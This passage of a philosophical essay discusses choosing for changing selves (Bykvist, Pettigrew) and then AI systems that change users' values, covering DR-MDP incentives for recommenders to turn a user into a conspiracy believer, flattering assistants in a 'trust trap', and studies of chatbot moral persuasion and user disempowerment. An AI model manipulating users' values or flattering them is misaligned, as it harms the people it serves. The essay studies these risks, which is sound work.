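Bykvist compares only people's ratings of the lives they are leading. The married self rates married life at −2 and the single self rates single life at 6, so it is better to stay single. The single self also rates marriage at 8, but that rating doesn't count because this person never marries and would dislike marriage if they did. Bykvist had already applied this idea to prudent choice in *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006), arguing that how people would have felt about a life they never led is irrelevant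 to what they ought to do.

The rule can override a preference that both selves share. Suppose a person living life A would rate A at 0 and life B at −2, but if living B would rate A at 8 and B at 6. Both selves prefer A, but Bykvist says B is better because the person would be glad of B while living it and indifferent to A while living it. Pettigrew similarly thought that the eager parent should stay childless.

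Bykvist rejects the idea of subtracting points for regret, such as the regret the single person in the table will feel about not marrying. Suppose a woman would be indifferent to a quiet life if she led it, rating it at 0, and would rate an adventurous life at 20 whichever of the two she led. The adventurous life seems better. Now add a blissful life that is out of her reach. She would rate it at 100 if she were leading the adventurous life, but at 0 if she were leading the quiet one. If regret is the gap between her own life and the best alternative, she would have 80 points of regret in the adventurous life and 20 in the quiet one. Subtracting these gives the adventurous life 20 − 80 = −60 and the quiet life 0 − 20 = −20. The rule therefore tells her to choose a life she would be indifferent to, just to avoid longing for one she could never have had.

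He adds that if regret would spoil a life for her, her rating of that life as a whole should already reflect it, so a separate penalty for regret would count it twice. Correctly predicting that she will regret a choice is therefore not enough to show that she should choose differently.

The rule gives a lot of weight to the attitudes of whichever self a choice produces. If the conspiracy material left Bob delighted with his life, his delight would seem to count in the material's favour. Bykvist assumes that the attitudes are rational, autonomous and authentic, which may exclude Bob's. But anyone applying the rule then needs a test for which changes are legitimate, and philosophers disagree about that. The rule also doesn't cover the nobleman, whose values at 25 differ from his values at 50, because Bykvist simplifies the problem by assuming that a person has the same attitudes throughout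 each possible life.

### Pettigrew's weighted average

Pettigrew proposes a rule for people whose values change during their lives. They should think of themselves as a group of past, present and future selves. The present self makes the decision on the group's behalf, and should use a weighted average of all the selves' utilities. In symbols, the value of an option is

V_G(a) = Σₛ Pₚᵃ(s) × Σᵢ αₛ,ᵢ × Uₛ,ᵢᵃ(wˢ)

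where

- *a* is the option, such as adopting a child.
- *s* is a state, meaning one complete way things might turn out, including the person's values at each time. Σₛ adds up the results for all the states.
- Pₚᵃ(s) is the probability that the person now gives to state *s*, supposing that they take option *a*. The *p* stands for "present".
- *i* numbers the person's selves in order of time, from 1 to *n*, and Σᵢ adds up the results for all of them.
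- wˢ is what the world beyond the person's own attitudes is like in state *s*.
- Uₛ,ᵢᵃ(wˢ) is the utility that self *i*, in state *s*, gives to taking option *a* in that world.
- αₛ,ᵢ is the weight of self *i* in state *s*. Each weight is between 0 and 1, and the weights in any one state add up to 1.
- V_G(a) is the option's value for the whole group of selves (*G* stands for "group"). The person should choose the option for which it is highest.

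The formula averages utilities but uses only present beliefs. Pettigrew explains this by comparison with someone who decides for a group. Everyone in the group wants true beliefs, so nobody can complain if the decision-maker learns what the others think and then relies on their own best estimate of the facts. But Pettigrew thinks values are not estimates of anything, so a decision-maker who used only their own values would treat the others unfairly.

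An illustration with invented numbers shows how the weights matter. A woman now rates becoming a parent at 2 and staying childless at 8. As a parent she would rate parenthood at 10. If she stayed childless, her future self would still rate that life at 8. Assume that she is certain of all this, and that her present self has weight α and her future self 1 − α whichever option she takes. Then

value of parenthood = 2α + 10(1 − α) = 10 − 8α

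value of staying childless = 8α + 8(1 − α) = 8

Parenthood wins if 10 − 8α is greater than 8, which means that α must be below one quarter.

| Weight of the present self | Value of parenthood | Value of staying childless |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8 |
| 0.1 | 9.2 | 8 |
| 0.25 | 8 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 8 |
| 1 | 2 | 8 |

The top row matches the rule of using the values she will have when she feels the effects, and the bottom row the rule of using her present values. If she gives her two selves equal weight, she should stay childless.

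The result also depends on how likely she thinks her values are to change. Suppose she thinks there is only an 80 per cent chance that they would change, and a 20 per cent chance that she would still rate parenthood at 2 after having a child. The average later rating is then 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4, and parenthood scores higher only if her present self's weight is below one sixteenth.

Pettigrew acknowledges a technical problem with averaging. Maura and Noni are deciding whether to see a film called *Washington*, which could be about the president or could be a political drama set in the city. Staying at home is worth 0 to both. Maura would rate a film about the president at 3 and a drama at −5, and Noni the reverse. Each is 75 per cent sure that the film is the kind she likes, so each rates going out at 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 5 = 1. If they average these ratings, they should go, but if they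 first average their ratings of each kind of film, each kind averages −1 and they should stay at home.

So the answer can depend on how finely they describe the outcomes. The same can happen with one person's successive selves, because each self's rating of a broad outcome such as parenthood depends partly on what that self believes about the child. The answer may never settle, however much detail is added. The philosopher Matthias Hild constructed a case in which the better option switches with each finer level of description. Pettigrew accepts that his rule is open to this objection but thinks he can answer it.

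### Scales, weights and selves who may never exist

The parenthood calculation assumes that the present self's 2 and the parent self's 10 are on the same scale. Decision theorists usually treat utility like temperature, which can be measured equally well in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Doubling all of the parent self's numbers would describe her attitudes just as well, but her 10 would become 20, and parenthood would have the higher value whenever the present self's weight was below two-thirds. The zero point also matters, because the parent self rates only one of the two options in the calculation. Adding 5 to all her numbers wouldn't change her preferences, but it would raise the value of parenthood without raising that of childlessness.

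Some philosophers, including Briggs, doubt that anyone can compare utilities even between selves of the same person. One could try by setting each self's worst outcome at 0 and best at 1, but this would hide that someone had come to care less about everything, as the eager parent does. It seems better to look for something that matters equally to both selves. If the woman has reason to think that a night of toothache would be exactly as bad for her once she is a parent as it would be now, she can use the difference between a night with toothache and one without it as a common unit.

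Bykvist points out that people often compare the strength of feelings, as when they say that Jane loves John more than Jake loves Kath. He suggests measuring how strongly each self prefers its life to something it is indifferent to, which would also give the scales a common zero. Because these comparisons will be rough, they are less useful when a woman's ratings would be as close as 10 and 8 than when she expects to love parenthood far more than anything in her present life.

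Choosing the weights is harder still. Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, thinks the rule has limited practical use because rationality requires only that the weights add up to one. She discusses Fernando, a character from the book, who can sign a binding agreement to give 10 per cent of his pension to charity when he retires. He wants to do this now, but knows that when he retires he will prefer to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. He should sign only if he gives his present self enough weight, and the rule doesn't determine how much weight to give.

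Pettigrew agrees that it leaves the weights largely open, but argues that some are more reasonable than others. A person can give more weight to selves whose memories and values are closer to their present ones, which favours signing. In a 2021 post for Open for Debate, also called *Choosing for Changing Selves*, he adds that people may owe something to past selves who made sacrifices for them. If a doctor worked nights to pay for medical school because she wanted to treat the poor, that might be some reason for her to turn down a later job offer from a private clinic.

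Burri replies with the example of Fernanda, whose values will change in the opposite direction. She wants portraits now and will want to give to charity when she retires. If she favours the self closest to her present one, she should lock the money away for portraits. Burri thinks Fernanda could reasonably give more weight to her later self because its values are morally better. Pettigrew's rule allows this, but Fernanda would have to decide which values are better before setting the weights, and the formula provides no way to do that. Burri still recommends the book because she doubts that any work in decision theory could offer much more guidance.

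Weights based on closeness also shift as the person changes. Suppose Fernando always gives 70 per cent of the weight to his current self, and this settles the matter each time. At 40 he would pay a fee to sign the agreement. At 65 he would pay another fee to cancel it, if he could, and would end up where he started but poorer. Critics see this as a sign of irrationality, but Pettigrew denies that being open to such losses makes a person irrational, much as Briggs did in the case of the woman who took LSQ.

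Another difficulty is that some future selves will exist only if the person chooses a particular option. Pettigrew's formula deals with this by letting each self rate only the life in which it exists. But in the Open for Debate post, he says we should consider future selves partly because our present decisions affect them. If the woman stays childless, she can't have treated her parent self unfairly, because that self will never exist. Harman's fourteen-year-old would also love her child, but that gave her no reason to conceive. A defender can answer that the woman is asking how good her life as a parent would be, and that the views of the person living that life are surely relevant, even though she owes nothing to a merely possible self.

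However, the same answer could justify strange choices. Suppose a pill would make the woman rate a life spent collecting bottle tops at 100, though she now rates it at 0. Even if her present self had 90 per cent of the weight, taking the pill would score 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 100 = 10, which beats the 8 for staying as she is. Pettigrew can avoid this by giving very little weight to a self so unlike the present one, since the weights can differ from state to state. If the collector had 5 per cent of the weight, the pill would score 5. But the woman would then need to explain why the collector deserves so much less weight than the parent, who may also be very different from her present self.

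### Binding a later self

People who foresee that they will want to undo a decision can sometimes stop themselves. The economist Robert Strotz analysed this in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955). Someone may prefer £110 in 31 days to £100 in 30 days, but on day 30 prefer £100 at once to £110 a day later. Strotz saw that such people could commit themselves in advance, for example by putting the money in an account that stays locked until day 31. If they can't, they should make only plans that they will carry out.

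The impatient saver's lasting values needn't change, and on day 32 he will probably be glad of the lock. But the nobleman may spend the rest of his life wanting his land back.

Psychiatric advance directives are usually closer to the saver's case. A woman with bipolar disorder may write, while she is well, that doctors should admit her to hospital during a manic episode even if she refuses. Dutch law provides for such documents, which are sometimes called Ulysses contracts. The woman knows from earlier episodes what she does when she is manic, and she expects to be grateful once she has recovered, so the selves before and after the episode agree. If Pettigrew's average gave equal weight to every week of a fifty-year adult life, an eight-week episode would make up only about 0.3 per cent of the total.

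There is still a case against binding her. The staff will hold her down while she is manic, and her fear will be real even if she later approves. Doctors may also mistake an ordinary change of mind for a symptom. If she comes to dislike her medication's side effects while she is well, they may read her refusal as the start of an episode and use her own directive to override it. Clear criteria for when the directive applies would reduce this risk, as would an easy way to revise it while she is well.

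Binding is more controversial if the person will never return to their earlier values. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Ronald Dworkin discusses Margo, who has dementia but seems happy. He asks what doctors should do if, years earlier, she had signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness. Dworkin thinks they should follow it, because it expresses her view of what gave her life its value. Rebecca Dresser objects that Margo now has a life she enjoys and no longer has the concerns that would have led her to sign. Bykvist's point about ideals supports Dworkin, since Margo may have wanted doctors to follow the document even after she stopped caring about it. But her earlier self would not live with the result, and she may have imagined dementia as worse than it turned out to be for her.

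Self-binding protects bad values as well as good ones. A young man from a slave-owning family could sign a document like the nobleman's to make sure that he never freed anyone. Even someone with good ideals may later learn something that they would have wanted to know when they signed. The nobleman's wife could agree to revoke his document, which left some room for this, but he asked her to promise that she never would. Without that promise, she could have asked him at fifty why he had changed his mind. She could have agreed to revoke the document and look for a better plan if he had discovered that the plots would be too small to feed a family, and refused if he had only grown used to being rich.

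## AI systems that change the values they are meant to serve

The Russian nobleman could ask his wife to guard his ideals because she wasn't the cause of his losing them. But an AI assistant that someone uses for years may change the values by which they judge its help, because it recommends what they read, answers their questions and drafts their messages. Its developers have to decide which of the person's values it should serve, even though its behaviour will partly determine what those values become.

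### A person whose reward function changes

Researchers often describe an AI system's task as a *Markov decision process*. At each step the system takes an action, and the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. Developers train the system to maximise its total reward. The reward function never changes, so this description suits a robot that stacks boxes better than an assistant whose user may change their mind about what is worth doing.

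Carroll and colleagues therefore propose a *Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process* (DR-MDP), which has five parts:

- *S* is the set of possible states of the world.
- Θ is the set of cognitive states that the person could be in.
- *A* is the set of actions that the system can take.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that the world moves to state s′ and the person to cognitive state θ′, if they start in s and θ and the system takes action *a*.
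- R_θ(s, a, s′) is the score that the person, when in cognitive state θ, gives to a step in which the system takes action *a* and the world moves from s to s′.

In a dynamic reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP), an action can change the person's reward function as well as the world. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. In an ordinary Markov decision process, the best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward. In a DR-MDP, someone first has to decide which of the person's reward functions to use. Carroll and colleagues call a case *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy is best by every reward function the person could come to have.

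Bob's case is ambiguous in this way. At each step the system can either show him conspiracy material or do nothing. Showing him the material makes him a believer or keeps him one, while doing nothing returns him to his natural state or leaves him in it. He scores the material at −100 before he believes it and +100 afterwards. Suppose doing nothing is always worth 0, the system shows him the material at every step, and each step's value is the score Bob gives it at the time.

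| Step | Bob at the start of the step | Score | Total so far | Total if the system had done nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not a believer | −100 | −100 | 0 |
| 2 | Believer | +100 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Believer | +100 | 100 | 0 |
| 4 | Believer | +100 | 200 | 0 |

The two policies score equally after two steps, and showing the material scores higher from the third step on. A system that plans at least three steps ahead will therefore turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. It will do this even without being given the goal of changing him, because his beliefs affect its score.

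If Bob the believer scored the material at +10 instead of +100, this would only take longer. The total would return to 0 at step 11 and be positive from step 12. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this result for simple cases with two reward functions, no randomness and no way to reverse the change. In these cases, if the long-run average score after changing the person is higher than the best the system could achieve without changing them, then influencing them is the best policy for any system that plans far enough ahead.

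The calculation also adds a −100 from one self to a +100 from another, as if the two were on a common scale. Pettigrew's weighted average has the same problem, but someone using his rule would have to think about it. A recommender system that counts clicks weights clicks from either Bob equally, though nobody decided that it should.

Developers could try making the system plan less far ahead. A system that planned only one step ahead would leave Bob alone, and no system can learn a form of influence that takes longer than the period it plans for. But short planning encourages other kinds of influence. A misleading headline gets a click now but makes the reader trust the site less later, so a system that ignores everything after the click will keep choosing such headlines. YouTube explored longer planning partly for this reason. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no planning period removes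 every incentive to influence people.

### Eight objectives

If changing the planning period is not enough, developers can change what the system maximises. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. In the table below, R(θ, t) is the score the person would give step *t* when in cognitive state θ. The person's actual cognitive state is θ(0) at the start, θ(t) at step *t* and θ(H) at the end. Σₜ sums over all steps, and the system maximises the expected value of the formula.

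| Objective | Formula | Rationale | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Σₜ R(θ(t), t) | The person living through a moment should be the one to judge it | Rewards the system for making people easier to please, as with Bob |
| Final reward | Σₜ R(θ(H), t) | People judge best with hindsight | Ignores all earlier objections, so the system influences Bob even if it plans only one step ahead |
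| Initial reward | Σₜ R(θ(0), t) | The system should gain nothing by changing values if only the original ones count | Locks in the person's first values, and can still lead the system to change them |
| Natural shifts reward | Σₜ Σ_θ P(θ(t) = θ if the system does nothing) × R(θ, t) | People's values would develop anyway, so the system should serve the ones they would have had without it | Gives up on helping people develop better values than they would have had, and can still lead to unwanted influence |
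| Constrained real-time reward | Σₜ R(θ(t), t), using only policies under which the person's values develop as they would have without the system | With influence ruled out, the system can safely serve the person at each moment | Rules out welcome influence too, and may leave little except inaction |
| Myopic reward | R(θ(t), t) for the present step only | A system that ignores the future can't plan to change anyone | Allows misleading headlines, and makes the system less capable |
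| Privileged reward | Σₜ R(θ(p), t), where θ(p) is a cognitive state that the developers have picked | If one set of values is correct, the system should use it | Someone has to pick it, as in coherent extrapolated volition, and serving it can still move the person away from it |
| ParetoUD | Any unambiguously desirable policy that no other such policy improves on | No possible self should be worse off than if the system didn't exist | Often allows only inaction |

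The first three resemble ways developers already train AI systems. A recommender system trained on clicks maximises something like real-time reward, since people click on what they want at that moment. Training an assistant on people's ratings of its replies is closer to maximising final reward. Developers who learn a person's preferences once and then train a system on them are using the initial reward.

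Initial reward seems the safest of these, and it protects Bob if he starts out wanting nothing to do with conspiracies. But if he is already a believer when the system learns his preferences, the system will keep showing him the material. If he later loses interest by chance, it will try to revive his interest. Relearning his preferences every month may not help, because as a believer he will ask for more of the same. In a similar example from Carroll and colleagues, Charlie starts using a therapy chatbot while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot may encourage these patterns even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

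Serving someone's initial values can also change those values. An assistant that maximises Derek's initial reward will motivate him to become a poet. It will keep encouraging him even when he scores life as a poet at −10 per step, because its objective counts only his original ambition. Maximising the natural shifts reward has the same result, since Derek would have kept his ambition if the assistant had left him alone.

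The constrained objective avoids this by forbidding all influence, but it would also prevent an assistant from helping Ruth care more about animals if she wouldn't have managed it alone. A tutor or therapist would also be hard to build on this principle, because people go to them to be changed.

Under five of the eight objectives, the AI system would leave Bob alone if he started out as a non-believer. The choice between them therefore depends on cases like Derek's and Ruth's, where they fail in different ways.

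### Requiring every possible self to agree

The last objective in the table relies on a condition that Carroll and colleagues call *unambiguous desirability*. Write EU_θ for the expected total when the person's scores in cognitive state θ apply to every step. A policy is unambiguously desirable if

EU_θ(policy) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing), for every θ in Θ

In other words, every self the person could become has to rate the policy at least as highly as having no system. Doing nothing always meets this condition, so the full objective adds a second one, *Pareto efficiency*. A policy is Pareto efficient if no other unambiguously desirable policy is better by one reward function and at least as good by all the others.

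This test has the advantage of needing no common scale, because it never compares one self's scores with another's. Doubling all of Bob the believer's scores would change the real-time total but not whether a policy passes the test.

However, each of a person's possible selves has a veto. Suppose Ruth could end up in one of three cognitive states, and her assistant could help her in one of two ways. The scores in this example are invented.

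| Policy | Ruth as she is now | Ruth if she comes to care about animals | Ruth if she comes to resent being lectured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Suggest vegetarian recipes | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Suggest recipes and films about farms | 3 | 9 | −4 |

If Ruth could only be in one of the first two states, recipes and films would be the better policy. The possibility that she might become resentful rules that policy out and leaves only recipes. A fourth self who hated cooking might rule out recipes as well. Adding more possible selves can only remove policies, so the more widely a person's values could vary, the more likely that only inaction will be left. In Bob's case, two selves are enough to leave only inaction, because the Bob who hasn't been influenced objects to any conspiracy material.

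Some of the selves with a veto would exist only if the system created them. Suppose the system could show Bob reliable news instead, which he would rate at 50 now and at −1 if he were a believer. Because the system could make him a believer, the −1 would rule out the news even if he never became one. Developers could exclude such selves, but they would then have to decide which changes are illegitimate, and this test was designed to avoid that judgement.

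The test also depends on what would happen without the system. This baseline is fairly clear for a therapy chatbot that a person could choose not to use, but less so for a website that has to put its videos in some order. Carroll and colleagues accept that the baseline is hard to define. They add that if a system has no unambiguously good actions available, developers may need to ask whether they should build it.

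### Assistants that hold people back

Bob's system changes him because it gains by doing so. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, models a different danger in a population where everyone has a personal assistant that learns and acts on its user's values. Each assistant can keep its user's values from developing, even though it isn't trying to change anyone.

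As in Kovařík's landscape, values are points in a space. V is the position of the user's values and M is the assistant's estimate of it. E is the position that would suit current social conditions best, and it moves as those conditions change. The assistant updates its estimate at each step:

M(t + 1) = (1 − λ) × M(t) + λ × V(t)

The user's values then change as follows, leaving out the influence of friends and random exploration:

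V(t + 1) = V(t) + α × (M(t) − V(t)) + w × (E(t) − V(t))

Here λ is how quickly the assistant learns, α is how strongly it pulls the user towards its estimate, and *w* is how quickly the user learns from experience. The estimate is an average of the user's past values, so the assistant always pulls the user towards the past.

If E moves at a constant speed *v*, the user ends up following it at a fixed distance:

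distance = (v / w) × (1 + α / λ)

With the model's usual settings (v = 0.002, w = 0.05, α = 0.1 and λ = 0.1), the distance is 0.08, double the 0.04 it would be without the assistant's pull. Raising α to 0.4 increases the distance to 0.2.

The user may not notice, because the gap between V and M is only v/λ, or 0.02, however strongly the assistant pulls. In the model, people use an assistant less if it misjudges their values, but with so small a gap they would still use it 99.8 per cent of the time at the usual settings. Tomašev and colleagues call this a *trust trap*, in which the user and the assistant agree with each other while both fall behind. Flattery makes the trap harder to escape because it hides what little disagreement there is.

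Assistants could also slow change across whole societies. In another version of the model, social conditions depend partly on the population's average values. If conditions respond to those values as quickly as people learn from experience, society changes at half of *v* when assistants exert no pull, and at a third of *v* when α equals λ.

These results follow closely from the assumptions. Anything that pulls people towards their past slows them down as they follow a moving target, so it is unsurprising that the best value of α is zero. Tomašev and colleagues used equations and simulations, with no data from real users. They showed how assistants could hold people back, but not whether they do.

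The model also treats E as the right place for people's values. In a country that was turning to persecution, someone whose assistant reminded them of their old principles would count as poorly adapted. Tomašev and colleagues say that they make no ethical claims and that resisting social change can be a moral necessity. But treating E as the right place is a serious problem for their proposed remedy, *adaptive alignment*, in which the assistant pulls less strongly and learns faster when the user is far from E. The assistant would stop supporting people's principles just when society had moved away from them. The remedy also requires knowing where E is.

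Tomašev and colleagues connect their result to Pettigrew's rule: they note that an assistant which learns only from a person's history gives no weight to that person's future selves. They also build on work by Kanwal and Tran (2026), who treat alignment as guiding how one user's values develop over time. Giving weight to future selves and guiding a user's development both require some view of which developments are good. For example, an assistant that gave weight to Bob's future selves would have to decide whether the believer was one of them.

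### Experiments on moral judgement

Tomašev and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Costello and colleagues in which short conversations with an AI system reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 20 per cent for at least two months. A system might therefore be able to reverse a harmful change in Bob's views as well as cause one. But the experiment measured factual beliefs, and it is harder to show that a conversation has changed someone's values.

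In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) claim to have changed people's moral values through short conversations with a chatbot. They asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to read descriptions of eight scenes and rate how immoral each was from 1 to 9. In one scene, a teacher hit a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class. After each rating, the participant talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the same scene again. In four of the conversations, the chatbot discussed the scene and tried to change the rating without saying so. In the other four, a chatbot talked about something neutral, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. About two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated all the scenes once more.

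The chatbot argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. If the rating was exactly 5, it chose a direction at random.

| Conversation | First rating | Rating just afterwards | Rating two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Neutral topic (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

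Some or all of the chatbot's apparent effect, which went in both directions and grew with time, may be *regression to the mean*. Ratings are noisy, so someone who gives an unusually high rating today will probably give a lower one next time, even if nobody tries to persuade them. Unusually low ratings also tend to rise. The chatbot was pushing each rating in the direction it would tend to move anyway. The average stayed steady after neutral conversations, but that doesn't rule out regression to the mean, because the average combines high ratings that might fall with low ratings that might rise.

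The study's overall measure of persuasion has the same weakness. It divides the change in each rating by the first rating. After a persuasive conversation, any change in the direction the chatbot pushed counts as positive, whereas after a neutral one only a rise does. If one rating fell from 8 to 7 and another rose from 3 to 4, the changes would average +0.23 after persuasive conversations that pushed in those directions, but only +0.10 after neutral ones.

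Teng and colleagues also made a fairer comparison by splitting the ratings from neutral conversations into those that started above 5 and those that started below it. Neither group changed significantly within the session, but the ratings that the chatbot had argued about did. Regression to the mean is therefore unlikely to explain the immediate effect, although the leniency result was only just statistically significant. Participants could also easily have remembered their ratings for five minutes, which would keep regression from appearing so soon.

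It did appear after two weeks. High ratings from the neutral conversations fell significantly, while those that the chatbot had already lowered stayed about the same. Teng and colleagues take this as evidence that the persuasion lasted, but the gap between persuaded and unpersuaded ratings had narrowed. They don't compare how far each group moved between the first rating and the last, which they would need to do to measure the remaining effect. The ratings that the chatbot argued down fell by 0.67 points overall. If similar ratings fell by 0.6 without persuasion, the chatbot would be responsible for less than 0.1 of a point.

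Low ratings rose more, by 1.25 points within the session, so more of that change may have remained. But that figure comes from only 26 people, and the same comparison is missing. The neutral conversations also weren't about the scenes. Thinking about the teacher for five minutes might moderate an extreme rating whichever side the chatbot took.

It is also unclear whether the participants' values changed. The chatbot's instructions suggested raising matters such as the wrongdoer's motives, the pressure they were under and whether the harm could be undone. A participant who now imagines an exhausted teacher giving a child a light tap may rate the scene as less immoral without caring any less about cruelty to children. The participants' views on how severely to punish the wrongdoers changed much less consistently. Participants found the two kinds of chatbot equally likeable and convincing. Teng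 and colleagues infer from this that they didn't notice the attempt to influence them, but people can like a chatbot and still notice that it keeps disagreeing with them.

Regression would be less of a problem if the chatbot's side of the argument were assigned at random. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used this design in an experiment with 124 people. The participants first judged 20 moral dilemmas on their own. A week later, they discussed the same dilemmas with one of two chatbots, assigned at random. One reasoned from moral rules (*deontology*) and the other from overall consequences (*utilitarianism*). Two weeks after that, they judged the dilemmas alone again.

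Each dilemma asked whether a harmful act was appropriate. In ten of them the harm would produce the better overall result, and in the other ten it would not. The researchers scored the answers with a standard method called process dissociation. If a person rejects a share *x* of the acts that would not produce the better result, and a share *y* of those that would, then

utilitarian score = x − y

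deontological score = y / (1 − utilitarian score)

Someone who rejects nine of the first ten acts and five of the second ten has a utilitarian score of 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 and a deontological score of 0.5 / 0.6 = 0.83. The utilitarian score measures how strongly good consequences affect their judgement, and the deontological score measures how often they reject harm when consequences don't determine their judgement.

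Each chatbot raised the score for its own principle and left the other score roughly unchanged. The two groups started out almost identical. After the conversations, their average deontological scores were 0.90 standard deviations apart, and their average utilitarian scores were 0.98 apart. Two weeks later, these gaps had narrowed to 0.53 and 0.73. Regression to the mean would affect both groups alike, so it can't have produced the gaps. Lyu and colleagues describe the decay as slight, but that seems to understate it for the deontological scores, where the gap shrank by about two-fifths.

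The lasting difference is better evidence of changed values than anything in the Hong Kong study, but the participants judged the same 20 dilemmas every time, so some may have remembered the verdicts they had reached with the chatbot. New dilemmas at the final stage would have shown whether they had adopted a principle or only a set of answers.

A second experiment by Lyu and colleagues partly tested this with 274 Americans, some of whom judged the dilemmas without a chatbot. Everyone then gave their opinion of 11 proposed policies, including compulsory organ donation, restrictions on gun ownership and freedom to have an abortion. The deontological chatbot, which had not discussed these policies, raised people's deontological scores, and people with higher scores were less willing to vote for all 11. The utilitarian chatbot had no comparable effect.

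This suggests that the conversations affected more than participants' judgments about the dilemmas. However, the link between deontological scores and policy opinions is a correlation, and the chatbot also lowered utilitarian scores, which might have pushed opinions the other way. Participants gave their opinions in the same session, so the experiment can't show whether any effect on those opinions lasted.

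Neither study's main results include what participants thought of the change once they knew how the chatbot had been instructed. Researchers could easily tell participants about the instructions and ask whether they are glad to have heard the arguments or would rather go back to their first answers. Their replies would provide at least some evidence of whether they endorse the change on reflection.

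### Regret in ordinary conversations

The experimental chatbots had instructions to promote a point of view, which ordinary assistants usually don't have. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for similar effects in everyday use by analysing 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. To protect users' privacy, other copies of Claude classified the conversations. When the researchers compared these classifications with human ones, over 95 per cent were within one severity level of the human classification.

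Sharma and colleagues study what they call *situational disempowerment*, which happens when people's beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't true to their own values, or they act against those values. A single conversation rarely reveals what someone's values are, so the researchers mostly measured the risk of disempowerment. For example, if an assistant tells a user whether her boyfriend is a good person without asking what matters to her, she may adopt its judgement in place of her own. The risk was moderate or severe in about 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 per cent of those on software.

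They also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened.

| What had happened | Share of conversations | Approximate number in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| The user adopted a false belief | 0.048% | 720 |
| The user acted against their own values | 0.018% | 270 |
| The user adopted a value judgement and later disowned it | None detected | 0 |

These shares are small, but for an assistant with 100 million conversations a day, 0.018 per cent would be 18,000. In typical cases, people sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had written, then came back to say things like "it wasn't me".

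Sharma and colleagues regard the figures as lower bounds because they count only people who said something. However, some of the 270 may not belong in the count. Many of the messages led to arguments or rejection, and a man whose girlfriend has just blocked him may regret the outcome and blame the wording. If she had replied warmly, he might have thought the message expressed his feelings perfectly.

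In a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down, conversations with moderate or severe risk of each of the three kinds of disempowerment received more approval than average. Approval was also above average when users had adopted false beliefs, but well below average when they had acted against their values or disowned a value judgement. This sample therefore included cases of disowned judgements, although the random sample contained none.

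People who choose to leave a rating may not be typical, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. But the pattern is what we would expect from the DR-MDP. A conversation may change the person who rates it at the end. Bob, for example, would give the system a thumbs up once he had become a believer. Training on such ratings therefore resembles maximising the final reward.

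It is less clear whether training has this effect. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which developers train to predict which replies people prefer and then use to train assistants. They had it choose between replies to 360 invented prompts designed to bring out disempowering answers. Its choices didn't change the share of such answers much, so the ordinary training signal neither strongly encouraged them nor did much to prevent them.

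The researchers could see only one conversation at a time, so the zero in the table doesn't rule out that Claude sometimes changes people's values in ways they would object to. A woman who ends a friendship because Claude called her friend toxic may regret it six months later, when she has no reason to reopen the conversation. Adopting Claude's judgement may also have no immediate consequence that makes her reconsider it, whereas a bad message to a partner often gets an angry reply within the hour. If she has fully adopted the judgement, she will see no reason to regret ending the friendship.

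Finding no cases in 1.5 million conversations rules out little. It lets researchers be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 3 in every 1.5 million conversations contain a detectable case, but a case is detectable only if the user disowns the judgement in the same conversation. How many conversations could be affected therefore depends on how often affected users do this. The figures below assume that the classifiers missed nothing.

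| Chance that an affected user says so in the same conversation | Affected conversations there could be in the sample |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | Up to 30 (0.002%) |
| 1 in 100 | Up to 300 (0.02%) |
| 1 in 10,000 | Up to 30,000 (2%) |

Users may rarely express regret after an AI system changes their values. Among users who adopted false beliefs, some ended relationships, lost money or got into legal trouble as a result, yet most still expressed belief rather than regret. A change of values would probably be even harder to detect through regret, since no fact would contradict it. Researchers would learn more by asking users about their values before they started using an assistant and again some years later, and comparing them with similar people who hadn't used one.

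## How an AI could warn people in advance

If an assistant can forecast a change in someone's values, or is likely to cause one, it could tell the person beforehand. It could warn "you will probably regret this choice" or "this will probably change you in a way you reject now but may later approve of". The two warnings need different evidence, and a person could reasonably heed one and ignore the other.

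### Two kinds of warning

A warning about regret predicts a person's later verdict. Suppose the woman with the job offer asks an assistant how people like her have felt about going abroad. It could write:

> Of 50 people in situations like yours who took jobs abroad, 10 said ten years later that they regretted going. With so few people, the real risk could be anywhere from about 10 to 30 per cent. They judged the move after living with it, and you might judge it differently today. I have no figures for people who turned such jobs down, and some of them will have regrets too.

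The AI doesn't tell her that she will probably regret going, because the chance is 20 per cent. Regret rates for large decisions are rarely much higher, so an honest warning will usually describe a raised risk.

A warning about value change compares the values a person is likely to have later with the ones they have now. Clara, the lawyer who planned to leave her firm after three years, could have received one at 25. The figures here are invented:

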